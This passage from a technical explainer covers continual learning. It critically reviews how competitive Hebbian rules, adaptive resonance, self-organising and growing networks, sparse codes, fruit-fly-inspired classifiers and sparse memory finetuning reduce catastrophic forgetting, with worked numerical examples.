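This is still a Hebbian rule. If y is 1 for the winner and 0 for every other unit, the update equals αyx − αym. The first term is Hebb's product, and the second is a decay that applies only when the unit is active.

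Rearranged, the formula says that after each win the new prototype is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the input, so a prototype is a running average of the inputs its unit has won. If α is constant, recent inputs count most. With α = 0.5, an input makes up half of the prototype when it arrives and less than 2% after five more wins. If α instead falls as 1/n, where n is the number of wins so far, the prototype is the plain average of all those inputs, and after 100 wins another input moves it only about 1% of the way toward that input.

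A network of prototypes can classify without an output layer trained by gradient descent. Each unit counts the labels of the inputs it has won and predicts the most common one. Training a language model steadily lowers the probabilities of unused words, but an absent class is not pushed down in this way, because a unit that does not win keeps both its prototype and its label counts.

*Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (Safa, 2024) explains that when network activity is sparse, the weights of silent units do not change, which partly separates what the network learns from different data. In a small demonstration, Safa trained two one-layer networks, a sparse Hebbian network and an ordinary linear classifier, on handwritten digits, one class at a time. The Hebbian network retained earlier digits much better, but the task was easy and the linear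 classifier had no protection against forgetting. The result therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not show how it compares with stronger methods.

### Hard, k-winner and soft competition

The number of units that learn from each input depends on the form of competition:

| Competition | Units that change | Size of each unit's update |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The winner | Full |
| k-winner | The k best matches | Full |
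| Soft | All units | In proportion to the unit's share of the competition |

Allowing k winners gives the network more possible codes but also more overlap. Soft competition goes further. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, use the softmax function to turn each unit's total weighted input, $u_k$, into a share between 0 and 1. With an optional temperature τ, the share and the update are

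$$y_k = \frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{u_l/\tau}}, \qquad \Delta w_k = \eta\,y_k\,(x - u_k\,w_k)$$

The update is Oja's rule with the first y replaced by the unit's share of the competition. A lower temperature makes the competition sharper. If two units have weighted inputs of 0.9 and 0.6, their shares are 57% and 43% at a temperature of 1, and 95% and 5% at a temperature of 0.1. Soft competition therefore confines change only to a degree, because losing units still change a little.

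Moraitis and colleagues proved that their rule fits a statistical model in which each input has one hidden cause. The proof assumes that the number of causes is known, that the parts of the input are independent given the cause, and that all inputs come from a single distribution. When the tasks change, the best fit to the current data changes too, so the proof does not show that the rule retains what it learned on old tasks.

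In 1993 the physicist Thomas Martinetz gave "competitive Hebbian learning" a second, narrower meaning: a rule that draws an edge between the two units that best match each input. The edges gradually form a map of which prototypes are neighbours. Several of the growing networks described below use both the winner's update and Martinetz's edges.

### Why competition alone still forgets

Changing only the winning unit protects the others, but an old task may need the unit that wins. For example, suppose there are two units, P at (1, 0) and Q at (0, 1), with α = 0.5. An old task supplies one input, then a new task supplies a different one twice.

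| Input | Distance to P | Distance to Q | P after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task: (0.8, 0.2) | 0.28 | 1.13 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| New task: (0.9, 0.8) | 0.70 | 0.92 | (0.9, 0.45) |
| New task again: (0.9, 0.8) | 0.35 | 0.92 | (0.9, 0.625) |

P matches the new input poorly, but Q matches it even worse, so P wins and its distance from the old input grows from 0.14 to 0.44. P would still win if the old input returned, but it would give the wrong answer because its label counts are now one for the old task and two for the new. Q has not changed.

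The remedy is to let the winner learn only if it matches the input closely enough. Suppose an input must lie within 0.5 of the winner, a limit called the vigilance radius. The new input is 0.70 from P, so the network leaves P at (0.9, 0.1) and adds a new unit, R, at (0.9, 0.8). If the old input returns, it is 0.14 from P and 0.61 from R, so P wins and produces the correct output.

The radius sets how far the network generalises. At 0.8, the new input would pass the test and pull P away as before. At 0.2, even the old task's input would have recruited its own unit, and the network would approach the look-up table that French wanted to avoid.

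### Adaptive resonance theory

Carpenter and Grossberg developed adaptive resonance theory (ART) to address the stability-plasticity dilemma. An input activates the stored categories, and the system selects the most active one as the candidate. The central step, the vigilance test, then compares that category's prototype with the input. If they match well enough, the system updates the prototype. Otherwise, it switches that candidate off and tries the next, and it recruits an unused unit if every candidate fails. The search is useful only when the system selects and tests candidates by different measures, because under a single measure no runner-up can pass a test that the best match has failed.

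Many versions of ART compare directions instead of distances. They scale each input to a length of 1 and take the dot product with the prototype, which is 1 for a perfect match. In the example, the new input and P at (0.9, 0.1) have a match of 0.82 after scaling. With a vigilance threshold of 0.8, P would learn the new input. With a threshold of 0.9, the network would recruit a new unit.

Ororbia (2021), in *Continual Competitive Memory*, compared several competitive rules while developing a system that groups prototypes into blocks for different tasks. The networks saw each Split MNIST image once, without task labels in training or testing:

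| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network trained by backpropagation | 0.61 | −0.47 |
| ART with a limit on the number of units | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| Hard winner-only learning | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| Soft competition | 0.83 | −0.07 |

All three competitive methods forgot far less than the plain network. But the plain network's 61% accuracy is suspiciously high. In a ten-way choice, a network that answers only with the last two digits it learned gets about 20%. The plain network may have faced an easier test than the prototypes did, so the differences in accuracy are less reliable than the general pattern.

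ART did worse than the simpler winner-only rule, even though it had a vigilance test. A likely reason is that Ororbia's version limited the number of units. When it exceeded the limit, it merged the two most similar prototypes into their average, which can blend memories from different classes. Ororbia cautions that more elaborate forms of ART might behave differently.

### Drift, order and growth

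A vigilance test does not stop slow drift, because it compares each input with the prototype's current position. Suppose P starts again at (0.9, 0.1) with a radius of 0.5, and the inputs (0.9, 0.5), (0.9, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.9) arrive in that order. Each input is 0.4 away from P when it arrives, so it passes the test and moves P by 0.2. P ends at (0.9, 0.7), and the old input at (0.8, 0.2) is now just outside its radius. The earliest form of ART, which takes only binary inputs, limits drift because its prototypes can lose active features but never gain them. With continuous inputs, a network has to slow or freeze its trained units instead.

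The order of the data also affects which categories form. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the radius and learning rate stay the same. If 0, 0.4 and 0.8 arrive in that order, the unit created for 0 also wins 0.4 and moves to 0.2, and 0.8 gets a new unit. In the reverse order, 0.8 and 0.4 share a unit and 0 gets its own. Writing in 2019, Parisi, Kemker and colleagues note that some versions of ART depend strongly on the order of training. They also found no extensive evaluation of ART on the continual-learning benchmarks of the time.

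Adding units can also make the network very large. Halving the vigilance radius can require four times as many units to cover a two-dimensional space, and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. Real data fills only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so the increase is usually smaller, but a network that receives new material for years still has no natural limit on its size. Capping the number of units forces the network to merge or delete some, and either can cause forgetting.

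### Self-organising maps and unused units

A fixed set of prototypes has a different problem: a unit that starts far from all the data never wins, so it never learns. The self-organising map, which the Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, reduces this waste. It arranges the units on a grid, and when one wins, its neighbours on the grid also move towards the input, by smaller amounts:

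$$\Delta m_i = \alpha\,h(i,b)\,(x - m_i)$$

Here b is the winner, and h is 1 for the winner and falls with distance from it across the grid. Neighbours pull idle units towards the data, and nearby units come to represent similar inputs.

The same neighbourhood weakens the protection against forgetting, because each new input also changes units that did not win. Training usually starts with a wide neighbourhood and a high learning rate and shrinks both over time. This works for a fixed dataset, but in continual learning, when a new task arrives, the map is either too rigid to learn it or still plastic enough to lose the old one.

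Researchers had expected these maps to resist forgetting because their units specialise. *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Self Organizing Maps with Internally-Induced Generative Replay* (2021) notes that very little work had examined whether they do, and proposes using the map's own units to generate old examples for replay. *Neuro-mimetic Task-free Unsupervised Online Learning with Continual Self-Organizing Maps* (2024) tested a classical map on a sequence of tasks and found severe interference and poor retention. An improved version, in which each unit has its own decay and keeps a running estimate of how much its inputs vary, retained much more.

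Other projects combine a map with a second network. *Continual Learning with Self-Organizing Maps* (2019) uses the map to send each input to the most relevant part of a classifier. GeppNet, which Gepperth and Karaoguz proposed in 2015, uses feedback from a later layer to decide when the map should learn. According to Parisi, Kemker and colleagues, GeppNet has to store the whole training set and did significantly worse than EWC on permuted tasks.

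### Networks that grow

Neural gas, another of Martinetz's methods, has no grid. It ranks all the units by their distance from the input and moves each one by an amount that falls with its rank. Growing neural gas, which Bernd Fritzke published in 1995, starts with two units and adds more during training. For each input, it links the two closest units with an edge, moves the closest unit and those linked to it, and removes edges that go unused for too long. At fixed intervals, it adds a unit near the one with the largest accumulated error. This fixed schedule is a weakness in continual learning, because a sudden change in the data may need many new units at once and a stable period may need none.

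Grow When Required, a network that Marsland, Shapiro and Nehmzow introduced in 2002, computes an activity a = exp(−d), where d is the squared distance between the input and the winner. If a falls below a threshold and the winner is already well trained, the network adds a unit halfway between the winner and the input. The threshold on a is a vigilance test.

Each unit has a habituation counter h, which starts at 1 and falls with every win. The counter also scales the unit's learning:

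$$\Delta h = \tau\kappa(1-h) - \tau, \qquad \Delta m = \epsilon\,h\,(x - m)$$

In *Lifelong Learning of Spatiotemporal Representations with Dual-Memory Recurrent Self-Organization*, Parisi, Tani and colleagues (2018) used τ = 0.3, κ = 1.05 and ε = 0.5 for the winner. With these values, a new unit moves halfway to the first input it wins. The counter later levels off near 0.05, so a well-trained unit moves only about 2.4% of the way. These smaller steps slow the drift that a vigilance test alone would allow.

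The extra condition leaves brief experiences less protected than repeated ones. In the same settings, a winner counts as well trained once h is below 0.1, which takes eight wins. If P in the earlier example has won only once, a poorly matching input will still pull it away, because the network is not yet allowed to grow.

The self-organising incremental neural network (SOINN) sets a separate threshold for each unit, based on the distances to its neighbours, instead of using a single radius for all the data. Units in crowded regions therefore match only close inputs, while isolated units match more distant ones. SOINN also periodically removes poorly connected units as noise. Part and Lemon used it to learn new objects from features extracted by a pretrained image network. Parisi, Kemker and colleagues point out two limits of this design: SOINN grows with the number of classes, and its ability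 to tell objects apart depends on what the image network originally learned.

In *On the role of neurogenesis in overcoming catastrophic forgetting*, Parisi, Ji and Wermter (2018) tested whether growth itself helps by comparing a Grow When Required network with a fixed one. The fixed network had 2,500 randomly initialised units from the start, and the growing network could add units up to the same limit. Both learned to recognise objects from CORe50, a set of short videos of 50 household objects in ten categories, and saw each batch once. After all ten categories, the growing network reached 83.2% accuracy and the fixed one 32.4%.

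Forgetting explains only part of the gap between the fixed and growing networks. With shuffled data, the fixed network needed 33 passes to become competitive and the growing network needed 16, so a single pass left the fixed network undertrained. A new unit in the growing network starts near the input that created it, whereas a randomly initialized unit may have to win many times before it reaches useful data. Replay did not significantly help the fixed network, because the network replayed memories from units that represented the data poorly.

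### Two growing memories

Parisi, Tani and colleagues built the growing dual-memory network from two Grow When Required networks. The episodic network learns individual objects, and the semantic network learns their categories. Both store recent context with each prototype, so the match depends on the last few video frames as well as the current one.

The semantic network uses labels to control its learning. It adds a unit only if the winner predicts the wrong category, and it updates the winner only if the prediction is right. So if a cup resembles a can the network has stored, the cup cannot pull the can's prototype towards itself. Ordinary vigilance lacks this protection because it accepts any sufficiently similar input, whatever its category.

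The episodic network also counts how often one unit wins directly after another. After each batch, it follows the most frequent links from each unit to produce a short sequence of prototypes. It then replays these sequences to both networks, so it does not need to store the original videos.

On a version of CORe50 in which new objects arrive in nine batches, the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
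|---|---|
| Dual-memory network with replay | 86.1% |
| Dual-memory network without replay | 73.0% |
| Standard network, retrained on all data so far | 64.7% |
| EWC | 26.2% |
| Standard network, trained on each batch in turn | 10.8% |

The dual-memory network beat even the standard network that kept all the old data and continually retrained on everything. That network should have forgotten little, so better retention cannot explain the lead. Part of the lead came from the video context, which raised accuracy on individual objects from 70.4% to 79.4% when Parisi and colleagues trained their system on shuffled batches. The other methods classified single images, so the table overstates how much the competitive rule contributed.

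When the system learned the ten categories one at a time, without replay, it named the category correctly 85.5% of the time, compared with 93.9% when it trained on all of them together. Accuracy on the category learned first fell to 79.5%. With replay, overall accuracy rose to 91.2% and accuracy on the first category to 89.2%. Growth and habituation therefore left some forgetting, which replay largely repaired. Results also varied with the order of the categories.

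Parisi and colleagues did not investigate deleting old units, although their type of network allows it. A unit that has not won for a long time may be useless, or it may hold the only memory of a task that has not come up recently, and its age does not indicate which. Parisi and colleagues suggest that replay could keep valuable units active enough to avoid deletion.

### Freezing units that have finished learning

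The units in the dual-memory network compete to match features from a large pretrained image network. Learning the features as well is harder. Protecting the prototypes in an upper layer is not enough, because any change in the layer below alters the inputs that those prototypes have to match.

*Hebbian Continual Representation Learning* (Morawiecki, Krutsylo and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using one wide layer that takes pixels directly as input. Its method, HebbCL, moves the weights of the most active unit towards each input. Once a unit's weights are very close to some input, HebbCL freezes them permanently and adds a new trainable unit to replace the frozen capacity. It therefore adds units after good matches, unlike Grow When Required, which adds them after bad ones. To represent an image, the layer keeps its k most active units and sets the rest to zero.

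Morawiecki and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They trained on MNIST without labels, grouped the resulting codes into ten clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the digits:

| Version | Cluster accuracy | Nearest-neighbour error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.1% | 6.5% |
| No new units | 29.0% | 8.8% |
| No freezing and no new units | 48.6% | 8.0% |

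Freezing without growth was the worst combination for clustering, because the early digits used up the trainable units. The differences were much smaller on the nearest-neighbour test, which labels each code by its ten closest neighbours. Most of the information about the digits was still present, but clustering could not easily recover it. On Omniglot, a set of characters from 50 alphabets, removing freezing and growth did not reduce cluster accuracy, so their benefit is less clear on harder data.

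A supervised version adds a group of units for each class and freezes the whole group once training on that class ends. It requires class boundaries during training but no task label at test time. On class-incremental Split MNIST it reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with about 19% for both plain gradient descent and EWC. On CIFAR-10 it reached 40.9%, and none of the other methods tested exceeded 17.4%.

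Forgetting may not be the main reason for the low CIFAR-10 score. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) report in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* that a one-layer SoftHebb network reached only 43.9% on the same images with ordinary shuffled training. A similar network trained by backpropagation reached 55.7%. The designs differ from HebbCL, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that HebbCL was close to the accuracy a single Hebbian layer can reach.

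### Deeper Hebbian networks

Adding layers had rarely improved Hebbian networks until Journé and colleagues developed a multilayer form of SoftHebb. Its layers are convolutional, so each unit, or kernel, scans the image for one small pattern. They trained each layer on a single pass through the data and froze it before starting the next, then used gradient descent to train a linear classifier on top. They also reversed the update for every unit except the strongest, pushing losing units away from the input. This improved the features, but learning is not confined to the winner.

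The network reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10, while backpropagation reached 84.0% in a network of the same depth. Earlier networks with hard competition had scored between 64.6% and 72.2%. The gap is much wider on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture with each method, reaching 26.1% with SoftHebb and 58.8% with backpropagation. They also found that SoftHebb depends heavily on particular layer widths and activation functions.

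Hua and colleagues narrowed the gap by taking the direction of each weight change from backpropagation and its size from the competitive rule, which raised accuracy in the same architecture to 53.7%. The method is no longer local, as Hebbian learning is, because it needs the network's output error. Neither they nor Journé and colleagues tested whether their networks forget.

Casciotti, De Santis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Incremental Learning for Audio Classification with Hebbian Deep Neural Networks*, using five SoftHebb layers and ESC-50, a set of 2,000 short recordings of sounds such as rain and barking dogs. The first task had 30 classes, and each of the four later tasks had five. All tasks shared the Hebbian layers, but each had its own output head, and a task label selected the head at test time.

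To protect the shared layers, Casciotti and colleagues adjusted each kernel's learning rate. They marked the 60% of kernels that were most active in a task as important and recorded how much each one's weights typically changed. In later tasks, when an important kernel's update exceeded its usual size, they reduced that update and also changed the learning rate of the remaining kernels.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
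|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy after five tasks | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| First task, after all five | 37% | 58% |
| Last task, just after learning it | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Backward transfer, in percentage points | −12.6 | −2.4 |

The adjustment almost eliminated forgetting of the first task, which had started at about 60%, but lowered performance on the newest task by two points. How it did this is less certain, because the method description specifies a factor above 1 to speed up the less important kernels, while the reported value is 0.15, which would slow them sharply. If that value is correct, much of the benefit may have come from reducing learning in general. The result also depends on the task label, so the network never had to choose among all 50 sounds.

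These experiments don't establish whether Hebbian learning itself protects old knowledge or whether the protection comes mostly from sparse activity and frozen weights. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) tested this directly on a network that combined an Oja-type rule with gating and kept 80 of its 1,024 hidden units active. Freezing the Hebbian weights at their random starting values raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. The paper concludes that Hebbian learning contributed nothing to continual learning, and attributes this to the fact that rules like Oja's find the main directions of variation in the data, which may not separate one task from another. That explanation does not apply to winner-only learning, in which each prototype settles on the average of a group of inputs. Morawiecki and colleagues kept Hebbian learning in every version of HebbCL they tested, so their results don't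 show how well frozen random units would have performed.

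## Sparse activity and sparse memories in larger networks

Competition can also protect old weights in a network trained by gradient descent. If a layer keeps only its most active units and sets the rest to zero, a training step does not change the silent units' outgoing weights. It does not change their incoming weights either, because a small change to those weights would leave the units at zero.

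Most training steps use a batch of inputs, which weakens this protection. If each input activates 5% of the units, a batch of 64 unrelated inputs would together activate about 96% of them. Sparse activity therefore protects old tasks only if the inputs of a new task activate mostly the same units, and those units differ from the ones the old tasks use.

### Local winner-take-all layers

In 2013 Srivastava and colleagues proposed the local winner-take-all layer, which divides its units into small blocks. The unit with the largest value in each block keeps that value, and the others output zero. With blocks of two, values of (0.8, 0.3) and (−0.2, −0.5) become (0.8, 0) and (−0.2, 0). Half the layer stays active, so by the k²/n calculation two unrelated inputs still share half of their active units.

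Srivastava and colleagues tested forgetting on a single pair of tasks, with one network per method. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, ran a much broader test. They compared local winner-take-all with three other activation functions:

- the sigmoid, which squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1;
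- the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero;
- maxout, which passes on only the largest value in each block.

They trained each with and without dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units and a random fifth of the inputs every time the network processes an example. For each of the eight combinations, they tried 25 random settings on three pairs of tasks: digits with two pixel orders, Amazon reviews of two kinds of product, and Amazon reviews followed by digits.

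Dropout improved results for every activation function on all three pairs. The ranking of the activation functions varied between pairs, and with dropout, only maxout was among the best on all three. Dropout turns units off regardless of how well they match the input, so it does not work by competition. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that it helps by making larger networks practical, which leaves more spare capacity. But on the reviews-and-digits pair, the best networks with dropout were usually smaller than those without it, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

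Their results show the best combination of old and new error that any of the 25 networks reached after any pass through the data. An experimenter could match these results only by checking the old task during training and stopping at the right moment. *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) later found that local winner-take-all performed about as well as ReLU. Maxout did somewhat better, but not as well as EWC.

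### A model of the fruit fly's sense of smell

In fruit flies, a much smaller fraction of cells is active. About 50 types of neuron carry smell information to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which adds up the signals from around six types, chosen roughly at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5%, leaving about 100 cells. These connect to output neurons that drive behaviour, such as approaching or avoiding the smell. When a smell comes with an electric shock, dopamine weakens only the connections from the active cells to the "approach" output.

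Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, turned this circuit into a classifier. A fixed random matrix of zeros and ones expands the input about 40-fold, and the model keeps the largest activities, $\phi_i$. It then strengthens the connections from the active units to the correct class j:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \beta\,\phi_i \quad \text{if } j \text{ is the correct class}, \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

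Here β is the learning rate, and weights cannot rise above 1. This is the Hebbian update with the label determining which output is active, and it needs no backpropagation.

Shen and colleagues combined handwritten digits with clothing images to make a dataset of 20 classes, then trained their model on two classes at a time, showing it each image once. The model had 3,200 units, of which 160 were active, and received no task labels at test time. The methods they compared it with used the same input features. Two of these were gradient episodic memory, which stores old examples and checks new updates against them, and brain-inspired replay, which generates old activity patterns instead of storing them.

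| Method | Accuracy after five tasks | Average loss per task by the end of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit-fly model | 86% | 7 points |
| Brain-inspired replay | 77% | 42 points |
| Gradient episodic memory | 69% | 24 points |
| EWC | 58% | 27 points |
| Plain network | 19% | nearly 100 points |

After all ten tasks, the model reached 75% accuracy, 11 points below a network trained on all the classes together. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, it reached 41%, still at least 15 points above the other continual-learning methods.

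In this model, only inputs from a class can change that class's weights, so the weights stay fixed once training on the class ends. The remaining 7-point loss must therefore come from confusion between old and new classes, not from overwritten weights.

To see what each part contributed, Shen and colleagues replaced the fly's learning rule with logistic regression, an ordinary output layer trained by gradient descent. This reduced accuracy on the 20 classes from 75% to 54%. Removing the sparse code reduced accuracy much further, to an average of 7% across two versions, when guessing would give 5%. The sparse code helped under either learning rule.

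The comparison may still exaggerate the value of sparsity, because the fly rule only raises weights. With 6,000 images per class and the learning rate of 0.01 used for the sparse model, any unit with average activity above about 0.017 reaches the maximum weight. In a dense code, nearly every unit would reach that maximum for every class, so the classes would be almost impossible to tell apart even without interference between tasks.

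The fly rule also differs from the classic perceptron, which changes its weights only after a mistake and lowers those of the wrongly chosen class. Suppose input A, from class 1, activates the first three of four units, and input B, from class 2, activates the last three. Each input appears once, A before B, and the learning rate is 1.

| Rule | Class 1 weights | Class 2 weights | Scores for A (class 1, class 2) |
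|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 3, 2 |
| Perceptron | (1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |

The perceptron corrects its mistake on B by lowering class 1's weights from the two shared units, so it now misclassifies A. Under the fly rule, both classes keep their connections to those units. In the experiments, lowering the wrong class's weights helped the model distinguish classes sooner but also made it forget faster, especially with similar digits such as 3 and 5.

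Shen and colleagues also analysed when sparse codes separate classes well enough for this rule. For one type of random coding, two inputs with similarity s share a fraction of their active units of roughly

$$\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{1-s}$$

where k of m units are active. With 5% active, unrelated inputs share 5% of their active units, inputs with a similarity of 0.5 share 22%, and inputs with a similarity of 0.9 share 74%. Sparse coding therefore does little to separate very similar inputs.

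If each class consists of at most N typical inputs, the rule can learn all the classes perfectly as long as this shared fraction is below 1/N. At a similarity of 0.5, each class can have up to four typical inputs with 5% of units active, and up to nine with 1%. Real classes vary much more, so the model needs features that already group each class's members together. In these experiments, the features came from image networks that Shen and colleagues had trained or downloaded beforehand and kept fixed.

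### Sparse distributed memory

The fly model is a version of sparse distributed memory, an algorithm Pentti Kanerva proposed in 1988. Each unit has a fixed random address and a storage vector. To write a pattern, the memory finds all units with addresses close to the pattern and adds the pattern's value to their storage vectors. To read, it finds the units with addresses close to a query and adds up their storage vectors. Patterns near the query dominate the total because more of these units store them.

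Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, rebuilt this memory as a network with one hidden layer. A unit's incoming weights serve as its address and its outgoing weights as its storage vector, and backpropagation trains both. The hidden layer keeps its k most active units and subtracts the next-highest activity from each:

$$a_i^* = \max\left(0,\; a_i - a_{(k+1)}\right)$$

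With k = 2, activities of (0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2) become (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). Bricken and colleagues also scaled the inputs and each unit's incoming weights to length 1, allowed no negative weights and removed the bias terms (constants added to a unit's input).

The layer received features from a frozen image network. Bricken and colleagues first trained it on ImageNet, starting with every unit active and gradually reducing k to 10. They then cleared the outgoing weights and trained on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time, with 2,000 passes per pair to encourage forgetting. The network received no task labels and had to choose among all ten classes. Final accuracies with 10,000 hidden units were:

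| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU network | 21% |
| SI | 44% |
| EWC | 65% |
| Sparse distributed memory | 71% |
| Fruit-fly model | 82% |
| Sparse distributed memory with EWC | 86% |
| Network trained on all classes together | 93% |

EWC did far better here than the roughly 19% that Morawiecki and colleagues found on Split MNIST. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to careful tuning and a change to how the network converts its outputs into probabilities. EWC and sparse memory also worked well together, because competition limits which units change and EWC limits changes to individual weights within those units.

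### Greedy units, dead units and stale momentum

Keeping only the top k units was not enough by itself. Bricken and colleagues altered one component at a time in a smaller version with 1,000 hidden units:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Allow negative weights | 57% |
| Add momentum to gradient descent | 54% |
| Set losing units to zero without subtracting | 38% |
| Start with k = 10 instead of reducing it gradually | 35% |
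| Train with Adam | 23% |
| Remove the length limit, or add bias terms | 20% |

A network that retains only the last pair of classes scores 20%. Bricken and colleagues conclude that every component is necessary, but that seems too strong for the ban on negative weights, which adds only six points. The length limit and the absence of biases are clearly necessary. Without the limit, or with biases, a few "greedy" units with large weights or biases won almost every competition, so each new task changed the same units.

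Other units are "dead", like the prototypes that start too far from the data to win. A layer with many dead units has fewer left for a new task, so learning that task overwrites more of what the layer learned from earlier tasks. Reducing k gradually prevents this by letting every unit move towards the data before the competition becomes strict, but it works only if the data then stay in the same region. When Bricken and colleagues trained the image network and the sparse layer together, many units died and the system could not learn continually. They attribute this largely to the image features changing throughout training. The sparse layer's protection against forgetting therefore depended on freezing the image network.

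The choice of optimiser can also undo the protection. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. If that fraction is 0.9 and a unit is active for only one step, nine-tenths of the resulting weight change happens after that step. Bricken and colleagues call this "stale momentum". Adam also makes unusually large updates when a unit becomes active again after a long inactive period. Bricken and colleagues avoided both effects by using plain gradient descent.

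Lowering k, the number of active units, reduced forgetting, but very sparse layers are less accurate when all the data is available at once. A wider layer could provide more active units without raising the active fraction, but it would make the network larger.

### Separating sparse updates from other causes

A sparse code affects both how a network represents its inputs and which weights it updates, so removing the code does not isolate the effect of the updates. In *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025) tried to separate the two effects using Cobweb/4V, which sorts images into a tree of concepts. Each concept stores the number, average and variation of the images it has received. A new image travels down the tree and updates only the concepts on its path. The system can also create, merge and split concepts.

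Barari and colleagues divided each of four image datasets into ten batches, with one class appearing only in the first two. They tracked accuracy on that class in three comparisons. Two used CobwebNN, a neural imitation of the system. CobwebNN learns by gradient descent and can update either one path or the whole tree.

| Factor | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | Cobweb/4V with a flexible or fixed tree | The fixed tree was less accurate but still forgot only gradually |
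| Sparse updates | CobwebNN updating one path or all | No substantial difference |
| Learning rule | Fixed Cobweb/4V or one-path CobwebNN | CobwebNN forgot sharply, while Cobweb/4V stayed stable |

Barari and colleagues write in their abstract that sparse updates help reduce interference, but this experiment showed no measurable benefit from them. They mainly credit the learning rule. Cobweb/4V keeps a plain average of each concept's images, like a prototype whose learning rate falls with every win, whereas CobwebNN's fixed rate gives more weight to recent images.

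This explanation would also fit the fly model, whose weights add up evidence from all of a class's images. But Cobweb/4V and CobwebNN differ in more than their step sizes, and Barari and colleagues did not test CobwebNN with a falling learning rate. The finding that sparse updates did not help also comes from only one neural design.

The language model in *The Art of Not Forgetting* (Atmuri and Bhogarajula, 2026) makes sparse codes by multiplying fixed random codes for two consecutive bytes of text and keeping the 64 largest of 1,024 activities. A competitive memory stores these sparse codes and slows change by updating a slot only when the match is close enough. An output layer predicts the next byte from the codes and the retrieved memories, and it learns by a local rule that multiplies its prediction error by its input activity.

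After each type of text, the system measures how far each block of output weights has moved on average and adds this to a running total, I. It then multiplies later updates to that block by

$$\frac{1}{1 + 5I}$$

so a total movement of 0.2 halves them. The rule resembles weight protection, but it uses past movement to estimate importance.

Atmuri and Bhogarajula measured forgetting as the average rise in prediction error on earlier texts, in bits per byte. The rise was 0.15 for their system, 2.25 for a transformer of the same size with a version of EWC, and 2.79 for the transformer without protection. However, their system predicted text much less accurately than a transformer, so it had less accuracy to lose. In a test with less training data, its forgetting ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 depending on the order of the texts.

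The result is weak evidence that sparsity itself reduces forgetting. In an earlier version of the paper, Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula (2026) say that their central claim depends on the rule that slows changes to the output weights. On Split MNIST, a system with sparse codes and this rule forgot no less than a dense one. Neither version of the paper reports how much the system forgets on text when it uses sparse codes without the rule.

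### Updating a few memory slots in a language model

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) applied sparse updates to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They replaced the feedforward network in one of its 22 layers with a memory of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, which correspond to the address and storage vector in Kanerva's memory. For each token, the layer runs four searches, finds the 32 best-matching keys in each, and combines their values. Lin and colleagues compare this to mixture-of-experts routing with a very large number of tiny experts.

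Training every slot that a batch reads still causes forgetting, probably because some slots help with grammar or other general abilities. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot a score, using a formula from document search called TF-IDF:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log\frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

Here c(i) is how often the current batch reads slot i, |B| is the number of background batches, and b(i) is how many of those read the slot at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches of general pretraining text.

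Suppose one slot receives 2% of the current batch's reads but appears in 900 background batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/901), or about 0.002. A slot with only 0.5% of the reads that appears in four background batches scores about 0.026, more than twelve times as much. The method trains the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model. The model still reads the other slots to produce its output.

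To test this, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, using a batch of paraphrases for each. They trained the values of only 500 slots per batch. They compared the method with full finetuning, which trains every weight, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices beside them. All three could learn the new facts to a similar level, but their scores on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by very different amounts:

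| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

A model that learns less will usually forget less, so Lin and colleagues also varied the learning rates, the size of the LoRA matrices and the number of trainable slots. Sparse memory finetuning still gave the best combinations of learning and retention. It was also better on a second task, learning from Wikipedia passages.

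The choice of optimiser explains part of the gap. The main results used plain gradient descent for sparse memory finetuning and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the other methods. Using AdamW for all three reduced the gap but did not remove it. The memory model also started with more knowledge from pretraining than the standard model.

Ranking slots only by how often the current batch read them increased forgetting, especially when the method trained just 50 slots. Using the trivia questions as the background also increased forgetting, because this no longer identified slots that other abilities needed. The method therefore needs a representative sample of what the model should retain, although it only has to store the counts, not the text.

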